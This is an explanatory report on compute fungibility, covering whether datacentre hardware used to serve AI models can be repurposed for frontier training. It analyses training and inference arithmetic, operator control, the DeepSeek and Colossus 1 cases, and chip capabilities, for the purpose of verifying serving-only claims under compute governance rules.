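# Compute Fungibility: Whether Hardware Installed for Inference Can Be Repurposed for Frontier Training

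## Background: what serving and training ask of the same machines

Compute fungibility is how easily an operator can switch computing hardware from one use to another, in this case between training and inference. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running a model with fixed weights to produce outputs, and operators call it serving when the outputs go to users. Most AI datacentres can do both, so someone may need to check a serving-only claim, which is an operator's statement that a cluster is "for inference only".

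The claim that a cluster is used only for inference matters because many rules and proposals restrict training, or require developers to report it, while leaving inference alone. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how the United States and the European Union set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training, above which reporting, capability evaluations and incident monitoring begin (President Trump rescinded the US order in January 2025). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines a scheme in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check the notification before granting access. The scheme would initially cover only large training runs. Under such rules, the operator of a cluster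 that only serves a finished model has few or no obligations, so operators benefit from describing their clusters this way whether or not the description is accurate.

There is also a practical reason to exempt serving. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that switching chips off is a trivial way to show that nobody is training on them. It is also expensive, since the same chips may be running services on which an economy depends. A limit on training that lets inference continue avoids that cost, but only if a verifier (the outside party that checks the operator's claims) can tell training from inference. Scher and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do not think the size of a training run will remain a good proxy for danger. They expect substantial danger to come from further training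 of existing models and from inference itself. If they are right, the exemption will become harder to defend even where verification works.

The idea of monitoring compute to check compliance with rules on training goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit intended it both for governments enforcing rules on AI development within their borders and for countries verifying one another's compliance.

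### The datacentre

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an AI datacentre as a group of buildings full of computers to train and run AI systems. The basic unit is the AI chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU) or a purpose-built accelerator such as Google's TPU. Several chips wired tightly together form a node, which may be a server with eight GPUs or a whole rack. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI datacentre. The interconnect, a network of cables and switches, carries data between chips and between nodes.

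*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed six months of records from a cluster at the Chinese company Alibaba, covering 155,410 GPUs and jobs from 81 departments. Each access switch in the cluster joins 32 to 64 nodes of eight GPUs, and a further layer of switches joins the access switches. Jobs that fit under one access switch communicate at full bandwidth, while jobs spread over several lose some of it.

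Scheduling software decides which job runs where. A user requests a certain number of chips, with memory and processors to match, and the scheduler finds free nodes and starts the program on them. Alibaba schedules jobs with a customised version of Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system. Online inference made up 54.6% of the workload that Li and colleagues recorded, offline inference (batch work such as evaluating models and generating data) 21.6%, and training 19.5%. The users who submitted the jobs supplied the job types in these records, so a verifier who relies on such a log to identify inference jobs is relying on what users declared.

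Other operators also routinely share machines between training and inference. NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* describes company clusters, some with more than 8,000 GPUs, that run large-scale language-model training and inference daily. *Kant* (2025) presents a scheduler that places both kinds of job on the same machines and is used in several datacentres. None of this shows that a serving cluster can host a frontier training run. The largest generative-AI job in Alibaba's records used just over 2,000 high-end GPUs at once, and the records exclude from-scratch training of the very largest models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters.

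### From a forward pass to a changed model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the chips turn each token into a list of numbers and multiply that list by each layer's weight matrices in turn, until the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. To generate an answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It keeps some intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache, so that the chips don't have to reprocess the earlier text. Generating an answer does not change the weights.

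Training starts with the same forward pass, usually on text whose next token is already known. The software compares the prediction with the real token and computes a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model was. In the backward pass, the chips work through the layers in reverse order, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These derivatives make up the gradient. Before the next batch of text, the optimizer update shifts every weight a little in the direction that should lower the loss, usually taking account of running averages of earlier gradients.

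Inference runs only the forward pass, so a cluster set up to train a model already performs the core operation of serving it. It is less certain that a cluster set up for serving can train a model, although the arithmetic is similar because the backward pass consists of two more matrix multiplications at each layer, the same operation that makes up the forward pass. Training differs more in its memory and communication requirements. The chips must store gradients and the optimizer's running averages, and replicas (complete running copies of the model) that train together must combine their gradients, whereas replicas that serve separate users can work independently.

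Developers usually train models in stages. Pre-training builds a model from scratch by adjusting its weights to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, called rollouts, and software scores them and updates the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Generating rollouts is itself inference and can take most of the compute. Rules that count training compute tend to add the stages together, but Epoch AI objects that a unit of compute does not produce the same improvement in each. OpenAI's o1 model improved greatly from a small amount of reasoning training on top of a strong pre-trained model, while spending the same compute on further pre-training would have changed its performance very little. A cluster too small to pre-train a frontier model may therefore still be large enough to improve one that is already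 pre-trained.

### Counting the arithmetic

Engineers measure both uses in FLOP, floating-point operations, and two simple estimates cover most cases. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025), in *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook from Google DeepMind, derive them in the chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. During a forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters (another word for weights) needs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass requires two products of the same size at every matrix. One gives the gradient for the weights, and the other carries the derivative back to the layer before. That adds 4N, and the total for training is:

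2N (forward) + 2N (gradient for the weights) + 2N (derivative passed back) = 6N FLOP per token

The sum omits the optimizer update because it happens once per batch, and a batch may contain millions of tokens. The 6N rule is older than the textbook. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) already put the backward pass at about twice the compute of the forward pass. Researchers now use the rule beyond ordinary pre-training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) applies it to each reinforcement-learning step, and *TESSERA v2* (2026) applies it to models trained on data about the Earth.

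Many current models are mixture-of-experts models, for which N has to be the number of active parameters. These models contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The idle experts take up memory but add almost nothing to the arithmetic.

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters. Running it takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training it on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same compute could generate 30 trillion tokens, or 30 billion answers of that length, ignoring the prompts. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 frontier model, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eighty times as much as this example.

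Both estimates can be too low. They leave out attention, the part of the calculation that compares tokens with one another and grows with the length of the text. According to the textbook, attention takes as much computation as everything else combined once the text's length in tokens is about eight times the model's width. For a width of about 8,000 numbers per token, that is about 64,000 tokens. Training can also exceed 6N when engineers discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them during the backward pass.

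A job's FLOP count is a poor guide to how much time and memory it needs. The textbook's chapter *All About Transformer Inference* uses the example of a model with 13 billion parameters. In training, the weights might take 40 gigabytes, the optimizer's records another 100, and the saved intermediate results around 2.5 terabytes, depending on how much text the chips process at once. Inference needs no gradients or optimizer records, and its single copy of the weights takes 26 gigabytes. The main addition is the KV cache, which takes 6.7 gigabytes for one text of 8,192 tokens.

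Training also keeps a chip's arithmetic units busier than text generation does, because it applies the same weights to a very large batch of tokens. A model generates text one token at a time for each user, so the chips spend much of their time fetching weights and cached results from memory. On Google's TPU v5e, an operator would need about 240 simultaneous requests before arithmetic became the limit for the main matrix multiplications. A fully occupied serving cluster can therefore perform far fewer operations than its chips are capable of, and estimating its training capacity from its serving output would give too low a figure.

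### Three readings of a serving-only claim

An operator who calls a cluster "serving-only" may mean that it cannot train, that it is not training now, or that it will not train later. People easily confuse these claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that a cluster cannot train models becomes testable once the operator names a size of run and a period, such as a run of so many FLOP within so many months. Without those limits the claim is nearly always false, because a chip that multiplies matrices can train some model, however small. The evidence consists of the number and type of chips, their memory, and the bandwidth between them and to the outside world, most of which inspectors can confirm on site without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart would use such evidence to excuse small or unsuitable facilities from further monitoring. The central weakness they see is that several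 clusters, each too small alone, might carry out a large run together. They add that some existing chips designed for inference are not limited enough to rule out training. A finding that a cluster cannot complete the run also stops being valid when somebody adds chips or rewires the network, so inspectors must come back or leave cameras behind.

The claim "It is not training now" is about what an operator does over a stated period, so the hardware alone cannot settle it. Evidence can come from measurements or from records. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) frames the question as a statistical test on a facility's power draw, where the null hypothesis is that the facility is doing inference and the alternative is that the operator has replaced inference with an undeclared training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting,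 in which the operator proves what every workload was, that none contributed to a prohibited run, and that together they add up to the datacentre's full capacity. The hard part is proving that the records are complete, because the operator could train on any chips they leave out. If the rule covers only large runs, the burden is somewhat lighter, and Scher and Thiergart would accept proof that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

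Sources disagree about how close such checks are to working. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that a verifier could check the division of compute between training and inference today or in the near future. Scher and Thiergart call verifying large training runs difficult overall, and judge that most of the mechanisms they surveyed need years of development. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whom the verifier faces. Scher and Thiergart assume a well-resourced state that is trying to deceive the verifier, and the Board concedes that rivals without mutual trust would need more secure hardware than now exists. A regulator dealing with a company that keeps honest records has an easier task.

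Measuring how an operator uses its machines now cannot establish that it won't use them for training later. A verifier would need some reason to expect the operator to keep a promise not to train, or at least assurance of learning quickly if the operator broke it. Continuous monitoring can provide that warning, and a legal duty to give notice before any change of use can penalize an operator that fails to do so. Hardware could go further by preventing the change. In one design that Scher and Thiergart discuss, a secure processor sits beside each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and restricts which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. Experts disagree widely on whether such devices could serve for verification between states, and the Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Without such a restriction, how much a verifier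 can rely on the promise depends on how well it knows who controls the machines and how quickly they could switch them to training.

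## Who can redirect the machines, and how quickly

An assessor should first check who controls the cluster, because the time it takes to change its use depends mainly on whose permission is required. A company that runs its own scheduler can probably move chips from serving to training in less than an hour, but one that must first recover its chips from a tenant may need months. Several parties can also share the role of operator. One firm may own the building and the chips, another may rent them to develop and serve a model, and a third may sell access to that model. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

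### The steps of a switch

To train overnight on nodes that normally serve users, an operator first drains them. The software that distributes users' requests stops sending new ones to those nodes, and the nodes finish the answers already under way. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported an average output speed of 20 to 22 tokens per second in early 2025, according to figures reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes under a minute and a 10,000-token answer takes about eight minutes. The operator loses no revenue while draining the nodes if the remaining ones can absorb the new requests.

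The operator then stops the serving program, which normally frees the chips' memory within seconds. This also erases the KV cache, which the chips would have to rebuild for any conversation a user resumes. DeepSeek avoids much of this work by also keeping cached results on disk. Over one day, 56.3% of its input tokens matched these stored results.

Next, the scheduler starts the training program, and each node reads its part of the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's records. The training data can stream in while the job runs. With fast storage, loading the checkpoint is quick. Scaling up the 13-billion-parameter example in *How to Scale Your Model* gives a checkpoint of roughly 11 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. DeepSeek's *open infra index* reports a combined read speed of 6.6 tebibytes per second for the company's storage system on a 180-node cluster.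 Reading 11 terabytes would take about a second and a half at that speed, and two and a half minutes at a hundredth of it. Starting the software on every node and connecting the nodes probably takes longer. DeepSeek uses the same storage system to feed training data, save and reload checkpoints, and hold the inference cache.

Before users return in the morning, the training program saves a new checkpoint, since any training done after the previous save would otherwise be lost. Writing is usually slower than reading, but even at a tenth of DeepSeek's read speed, saving 11 terabytes would take about 15 seconds. The operator then stops the training job, loads the serving weights (about one terabyte per copy for a trillion parameters at one byte each) and starts routing requests to the nodes again. It has to begin early enough to finish before traffic rises, or users will get slow or refused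 answers.

DeepSeek's accounts allow a rough estimate of the cost of switching a node between serving and training. Over 24 hours the company used 5,442 node-hours for serving. It put rent at $2 per GPU-hour, or $16 per hour for an eight-GPU node. It also calculated that the day's traffic would have earned $562,027 if it had charged its R1 price for every token, which comes to about $103 per node-hour. Actual revenue was substantially lower because many users paid nothing and others paid less. If each switch leaves a node idle for 15 minutes, a nightly round trip wastes half an hour, which costs $8 in rent or at most $52 in revenue. The operator switches when demand is low, so the lost revenue may be close to zero. In exchange, it gets perhaps eight hours of training from the node.

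DeepSeek did not publish a switching time, so the 15 minutes is an assumption. A job spread over thousands of nodes may need longer, particularly if some fail to start. But switching would have to take many times longer than that before the lost time became a serious obstacle.

### DeepSeek: serving by day, training by night

In early 2025 DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models on all its nodes during the daytime peak. At night, when fewer people used the models, it moved some of the nodes to research and training. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time, the number of nodes serving the two models peaked at 278 and averaged 226.75. Each node held eight H800 chips, a variant of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, so DeepSeek used 2,224 chips for serving at the peak and about 1,814 on average.

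If all 278 nodes were available around the clock, the gap between peak and average use left about 1,230 node-hours for other work, or 18% of the total. DeepSeek did not break these hours down further, and some may have gone to research that involves no training, such as testing finished models. It is also unclear whether "all nodes" meant the company's whole fleet or a pool set aside for this purpose.

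DeepSeek used the same number formats for serving as for training, to keep the quality of its service high. It used FP8, an eight-bit format, for matrix multiplications and for sending tokens to the model's experts. It used BF16, a 16-bit format, for the core of the attention calculation and for collecting the experts' results. Because the formats matched, an assessor could not have told from the number format alone which nodes were serving and which were training.

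DeepSeek spreads each running copy of a model over several nodes, so it presumably has to release nodes in groups of four for the units that read prompts and 18 for the units that generate text. The scheduler can handle this, but it moves capacity in larger steps than one server at a time.

An inspector who visited at the daytime peak would have found every node serving inference requests, but would not have learned how the nodes were used at night. Checking a statement about current use therefore requires records that cover the whole day, and preferably weekends and holidays, when demand may fall further.

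### Colossus 1: a change of tenant

Colossus 1, a datacentre in Memphis, Tennessee, changed use through a lease. xAI, which became part of SpaceX early in 2026, built the site for its Grok models. In May 2026, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would take all of the site's computing capacity, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs available within the month. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for most paying plans. It also stopped lowering limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers and raised the limits for developers who use its Opus models.

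The timing suggests that Anthropic wanted the site for serving, but it is weak evidence of what the chips are used for. The limits rose immediately, while the new capacity was due over the following weeks, so other machines may have carried the extra load at first. Anthropic also credited other recent compute deals for the increase.

Public statements differ in how firmly they commit the site to inference. Anthropic wrote that the capacity would directly improve service for Pro and Max subscribers, but did not promise that the site would do only inference. Tom Brown, its compute chief, wrote that the chips would be used for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* says the compute will go "primarily" toward inference, which leaves room for other work. None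 of these accounts breaks down chip-hours or mentions a contract term that forbids training. They show only what Anthropic said it intended, so an assessor would need workload records to determine how the chips are actually used.

Even if Anthropic uses Colossus 1 only for inference, the lease can increase the amount of training it does elsewhere, because sending users' requests to Memphis frees the machines that used to handle them. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software Anthropic built to decide which workloads run on which chips across its cloud providers. A company with such software can use one site entirely for inference and still shift its overall balance towards training, so an inference-only claim about a single site reveals little about the company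 as a whole.

SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses together, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it ran into delays when connecting Colossus 1 to the other two (Ludlow 2026, *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*). The other campuses were more than ten miles away, and ageing network equipment added to the trouble (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Difficulty in joining three campuses does not show that the chips on one of them cannot train a model. The Deep Dive also reports that SpaceX was shifting training work to its newer Colossus 2 site, which implies that Colossus 1 had been doing some. Some coverage drew a broader conclusion from the lease, that Colossus 1 could not train. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* blamed the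 site's mixture of chip types for making it unusable for training Grok.

The lease also determines who may control the machines next. SpaceX told investors in its share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that it could use its compute for its own AI, including Grok 5, which it was then training at Colossus 2, while selling some capacity to others. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, and either company could leave on 90 days' notice. The terms have since changed. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements in Anthropic's later filing, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can give notice on one from January 2027, which would end it by early April, and on the other from March 2027, which would end it by the end of May. The chips would then return to SpaceX, which trains frontier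 models, whatever Anthropic had said about their use.

While the lease lasts, Anthropic could switch to a different kind of job without waiting out a notice period, unless the contract restricts what it may run. The idle time during the switch would also cost little relative to the rent. Fortune (2026) put the capacity behind the $1.25 billion monthly payment at roughly 325,000 GPUs, or about $5.30 per GPU-hour. At that rate, leaving 220,000 of them idle for half an hour would waste about $580,000, or 2% of a day's rent for those chips.

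Reflection AI, which develops open-source models, also rents compute from SpaceX, and it was still training its models when Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported the deal. Renting from SpaceX therefore does not by itself show that a company uses the compute for inference, either.

### Why operators want machines that can change use

Microsoft has promoted to investors its ability to switch hardware between uses. On an October 2025 earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella said the company was building a "fungible fleet" for every stage of AI work from pre-training to inference, including post-training and synthetic data generation, as well as for older workloads such as databases and video streaming (Microsoft, 2025). He credited this flexibility, together with continuous optimization, for the return that Microsoft and its customers get on the equipment.

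One reason to want such a fleet is that demand varies. DeepSeek's traffic fell at night, and before the Colossus deal Anthropic had been tightening some subscribers' limits at peak hours. An operator that buys enough chips for the busiest hour has spare chips the rest of the day, and training can use them because no user is waiting for the result.

Software improvements can also free chips at a serving site for training, at short notice and without new hardware. Nadella reported that Microsoft had increased tokens per GPU by more than 30% in one quarter for two widely used OpenAI models, so the same traffic needs about 23% fewer GPUs. Growing demand may absorb the freed GPUs, and Microsoft said that demand still exceeded its supply.

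Equipment also outlasts the plans that justified it. Microsoft's commercial contracts, across all its cloud and software business, had about two years left on average. It spent roughly half of its $34.9 billion capital expenditure that quarter on what it calls short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, and the rest on assets, including large datacentre sites, that should earn money for 15 years or more. Even the chips stay in service through several generations of models. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI keeps the chips it rents for multiple years. An owner that could use its chips for only one purpose would risk leaving them idle when a customer left or a training run ended.

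Nadella was describing Microsoft's fleet as a whole to investors who worry about idle equipment. A fleet can be flexible overall while some sites do specialized work, so his remarks do not establish that every Microsoft building can host a large training run. But if a company tells investors that its fleet is fungible and tells a regulator that one of its clusters can only run inference, the regulator can reasonably ask why that cluster is an exception.

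### What limits redirection

Companies that both own chips and develop models face the fewest outside limits on how they use their hardware. Epoch AI explains that Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceX's AI division typically receive an allocation of computing capacity from their parent companies. A management decision can therefore be enough to move machines between serving and training. Developers that rent chips can do much the same with the capacity they lease, if their contracts allow it.

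Contracts bind the owner more than the tenant. The owner cannot take back chips it has promised to a customer without breaking the agreement or paying to be released from it. But the tenant's protection is limited, because its suppliers may also be its rivals. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini. A change in a supplier's plans can therefore alter how much training takes place in a datacentre even when the tenant's intentions stay the same.

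User demand is a commercial limit on moving hardware from inference to training, and it can be a strong one for a successful product. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute of all kinds. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports an estimate that less than a third of the company's compute bill for the first half of the year went to serving customers. If the share was similar in the second quarter, Anthropic took in more than six dollars for every dollar it spent on serving compute. A company would be reluctant to give up that revenue for a few extra hours of training.

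However, that ratio is an average, and a company would first drop the requests that earn least. Operators can also adjust demand. Anthropic had imposed aggressive usage caps when it could not keep up with developers' requests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, and tighter caps would also free chips for training. DeepSeek instead offered discounts at night, which fill quiet hours with paying traffic and leave fewer machines to redirect. Commercial pressure is also a poor safeguard against redirection by a government, or by a developer that values its next model more than a few weeks of revenue.

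Developers are least able to redirect capacity that a partner runs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer other companies' models through their own services, on machines they operate. Epoch AI notes that the developer may lack operational control over this compute and so be unable to reassign it to research. It estimates that the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers may be up to about a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet, and that such services accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Including or excluding partner-run capacity can change Epoch AI's estimates of a developer's compute by 10 to 25%.

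A developer can therefore truthfully say that it cannot train on those machines. But the cloud company runs them and may train its own models, so an assessor who accepts the developer's answer still has to ask the cloud company the same question.

### What to ask about control

Most of the evidence about who controls a cluster is in contracts, scheduler records and access lists, which an assessor can request before inspecting any hardware. The following questions cover the main ways a serving cluster could be reassigned to training.

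- Who can start and stop jobs on these machines, and who can overrule them? The answer should name the owner, the cloud company and the developer separately, and the list of administrator accounts should match it.
- Does any contract forbid training, or does it merely describe serving as the intended use? Only a prohibition gives the other party grounds to object, and it works only if that party can see what is running.
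- When can each side end the agreement, and who gets the machines afterwards? A claim by the present tenant should expire no later than the lease.
- How many nodes served users in each hour of the past year, and what were the others doing?
- How long did the most recent change of use take, from the last user request to the first training step? A record of a real change is better evidence than an estimate.
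- If this site has taken over users from another one, what are the machines at the other site doing now?
- How much traffic could the operator move elsewhere, delay or refuse, and what would that cost it?
- Has the company described the same machines to investors or customers as available for training?

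## Whether the chips can train

An operator with full control of a cluster still needs suitable chips to train on it. A seller's label is weak evidence of what a chip can do. Amazon named its Trainium chips after training, but customers also use them for inference, and a chip sold for inference may lack only the software needed for training.

When an operator says that its chips cannot train, an assessor should ask whether training is impossible, inefficient or unsupported. It is impossible if the hardware cannot store changed weights, and that limit lasts as long as the hardware does. It is inefficient if the chips can do the work but need far more time, power or equipment than better ones would, which a determined operator may accept. It is unsupported if nobody has supplied the software, and someone can do that later without changing the hardware.

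### Properties to check

A chip's arithmetic speed matters for training only in the number formats that training uses. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rough rule that halving the number of bits in each number doubles a chip's throughput. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so an advertised speed may describe 4-bit arithmetic, which suits serving better than training. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack performs 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, which by Epoch AI's rule is about 180 quadrillion at 16 bits.

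Training needs wider number formats than inference because each update to a weight is small. In BF16, a 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Engineers usually keep a second copy of the weights in 32 bits and apply the updates to that. A chip could therefore be fast enough at 4 bits to serve models well but too slow at 16 and 32 bits to train them well.

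The size of a chip's memory determines how many chips a model occupies, and its bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read that memory, largely determines how fast the model generates text. A large model is split across many chips that must exchange partial results at every layer, so the speed of the links between them matters. Serving a large model requires these exchanges too, so makers of inference hardware also have a reason to provide fast links.

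A data sheet is least likely to cover software. To train, a chip needs code for the derivative of every operation in the model, for the optimizer update and for combining gradients across chips. General frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX work out the derivatives automatically, but somebody still has to write efficient routines for each type of chip. An assessor can ask the operator to run a few training steps on a small model. Success shows that the chips can train, but failure is much less informative, since the operator may not have installed the right software.

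### Why generation waits for memory and training for arithmetic

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. It assumes that each stage of the work takes as long as the slower of two activities, doing the arithmetic or moving the data:

time = max(arithmetic time, data-movement time)

At 4 bits each, the weights occupy 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds. Suppose 100 users each send an 8,000-token prompt and want a 1,000-token answer. The rack processes all the prompt tokens in parallel, in one pass through the weights. By Epoch AI's formulas, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds and the data movement about 1 millisecond. Generating the answers takes 1,000 passes, each producing one token per answer, plus reads of the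 KV cache. Data movement then takes about 920 milliseconds and the arithmetic at most 50, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

Training resembles the reading of prompts, because the chips process a large batch of tokens together. A short calculation gives the point at which arithmetic becomes the limit. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations per token. If a chip processes B tokens together, it performs 2B operations for every two bytes it reads, or B operations per byte. Arithmetic is therefore the limit once

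B > peak operations per second ÷ bytes read per second

The figure of about 240 simultaneous requests for Google's TPU v5e comes from this ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth. A chip designed mainly for generation can have more bandwidth and less arithmetic, which lowers the ratio. It can still train, at the speed its arithmetic allows.

Serving can benefit from fast arithmetic, because the arithmetic needed to read a prompt grows quickly with its length. Operators can also fill idle arithmetic units by processing one group's prompts while generating another group's answers. Epoch AI finds that the rack reaches its arithmetic limit at about 870 simultaneous users with 8,000-token prompts, and at 130 with 25,000-token prompts. An operator whose customers run agents over long documents therefore has a commercial reason to buy chips with the arithmetic speed that training needs.

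### The memory sum for a large model

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models have 671 billion parameters. Serving one of them at one byte per parameter takes 671 gigabytes for the weights. Conventional training takes 16 bytes per parameter:

2 (16-bit weights) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (32-bit copy of the weights) + 4 + 4 (two running averages for the optimizer) = 16 bytes

The total is 671 billion × 16 bytes, or about 10.7 terabytes. On chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, such as the H100, the minimum numbers are:

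- for serving, 671 ÷ 80 = 8.4, so at least 9 chips
- for training, 10,736 ÷ 80 = 134.2, so at least 135 chips

With eight chips per server, that means two servers to run the model and 17 to train it. Real systems need more, because they also have to store the KV cache when running the model or intermediate results when training it.

A small, isolated group of chips can therefore serve this model without difficulty but have too little memory to train it conventionally. A large serving cluster can have enough memory. Fifteen serving replicas of nine chips each add up to the 135 chips that one training copy needs, and the operator can pool them if the network between them is good enough. At its daytime peak, DeepSeek was serving on 2,224 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which together had more than 16 times the memory needed for one training copy.

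With newer hardware, a smaller group of chips can hold the 10.7 terabytes. A single GB200 rack could do it, since it has 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI. Buyers had acquired about 27,000 of these racks by the end of 2025, along with 21,000 of the GB300 version, which has 20.7 terabytes. But one rack would take more than a year to complete the example run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the background section, even at its full 16-bit speed.

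Engineers can use less than the conventional 16 bytes by storing the optimizer's averages in fewer bits or in the server's ordinary memory, though this usually makes training slower or less stable. Fine-tuning can need far less memory. One common method freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so only the added weights need gradients and optimizer records. Even if an operator shows that a nine-chip group cannot train a 671-billion-parameter model in full, the group may still be able to fine-tune it.

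### General GPUs, TPUs and Trainium

General-purpose GPUs are the easiest chips to convert. NVIDIA advertises the H100 for both training and inference, with up to four times the previous generation's training speed on GPT-3 and large gains in running language models. The same software libraries support both uses. An assessor should presume that a cluster of such GPUs can train unless the operator can point to some other obstacle.

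Age only slightly weakens that presumption. Epoch AI found that, for leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Many chips remain in wide use after that. A company may move older GPUs to inference because newer ones train more cheaply, but the older ones can still do the training they did at the frontier a few years earlier.

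Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are nearly as convertible. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on both. sgopaluni explains in *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing* that Amazon intended Trainium for training and a separate line, Inferentia, for inference, but that customers can serve Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on Trainium2. Amazon joins 64 Trainium2 chips into a unit that software can address as one. The main obstacle to conversion is that Trainium needs Amazon's own software kit, so a developer whose training program runs only on Nvidia chips must first adapt it. A company that already trains on other Trainium chips can skip this step.

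### Chips designed first for inference

According to ABI Research, Google now positions the TPU 8t for large-scale training, in groups of up to 9,600 chips, and the TPU 8i for inference where users need quick answers. The 8i has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, more memory on the processor, faster links, and circuits that speed up operations involving many chips at once. All of these features can help training too, and 38 such chips have enough memory to hold the training state of a 671-billion-parameter model. Google's positioning suggests that the 8i would train less efficiently than the 8t, but none of the listed features would prevent it from training.

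An inference label on a GPU calls for particular caution because GPUs are programmable. *LLM ASICs and specialized inference chips (why they matter)* (2025) lists Intel's Crescent Island as an inference-only GPU with 160 gigabytes of memory. That label may reflect the market Intel has chosen and the software it plans to provide. An assessor would need Intel's documentation or a test to find out whether the hardware also lacks something training requires.

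OpenAI's Jalapeño has a better claim to the label. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced it in June 2026. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, report that it was designed from scratch exclusively for language-model inference. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not design it for training new models and still depends heavily on Nvidia and others. TechInsights, in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, calls the chip "inference only" and expects OpenAI to keep using Nvidia's products for training.

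These descriptions establish what OpenAI designed the chip for, but they do not identify a missing component that would prevent a backward pass. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that Jalapeño has run at least three models: OpenAI's own GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. It must therefore load weights from rewritable memory. Tom's Hardware saw what appeared to be one large processor surrounded by six modules of high-bandwidth memory, a layout much like a GPU's. On this evidence, training on Jalapeño is unsupported and probably inefficient, but it has not been shown to be impossible.

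The software gap may also narrow. TechInsights considers immature software Jalapeño's weak point, and says OpenAI uses its own coding tools and AI models to improve the low-level routines and adapt competitors' models to the chip. The same tools could presumably write routines for a backward pass. Only OpenAI uses Jalapeño, so outsiders cannot buy one to test this. An assessor would need access to the chip or its design documents, and OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place by the end of 2026.

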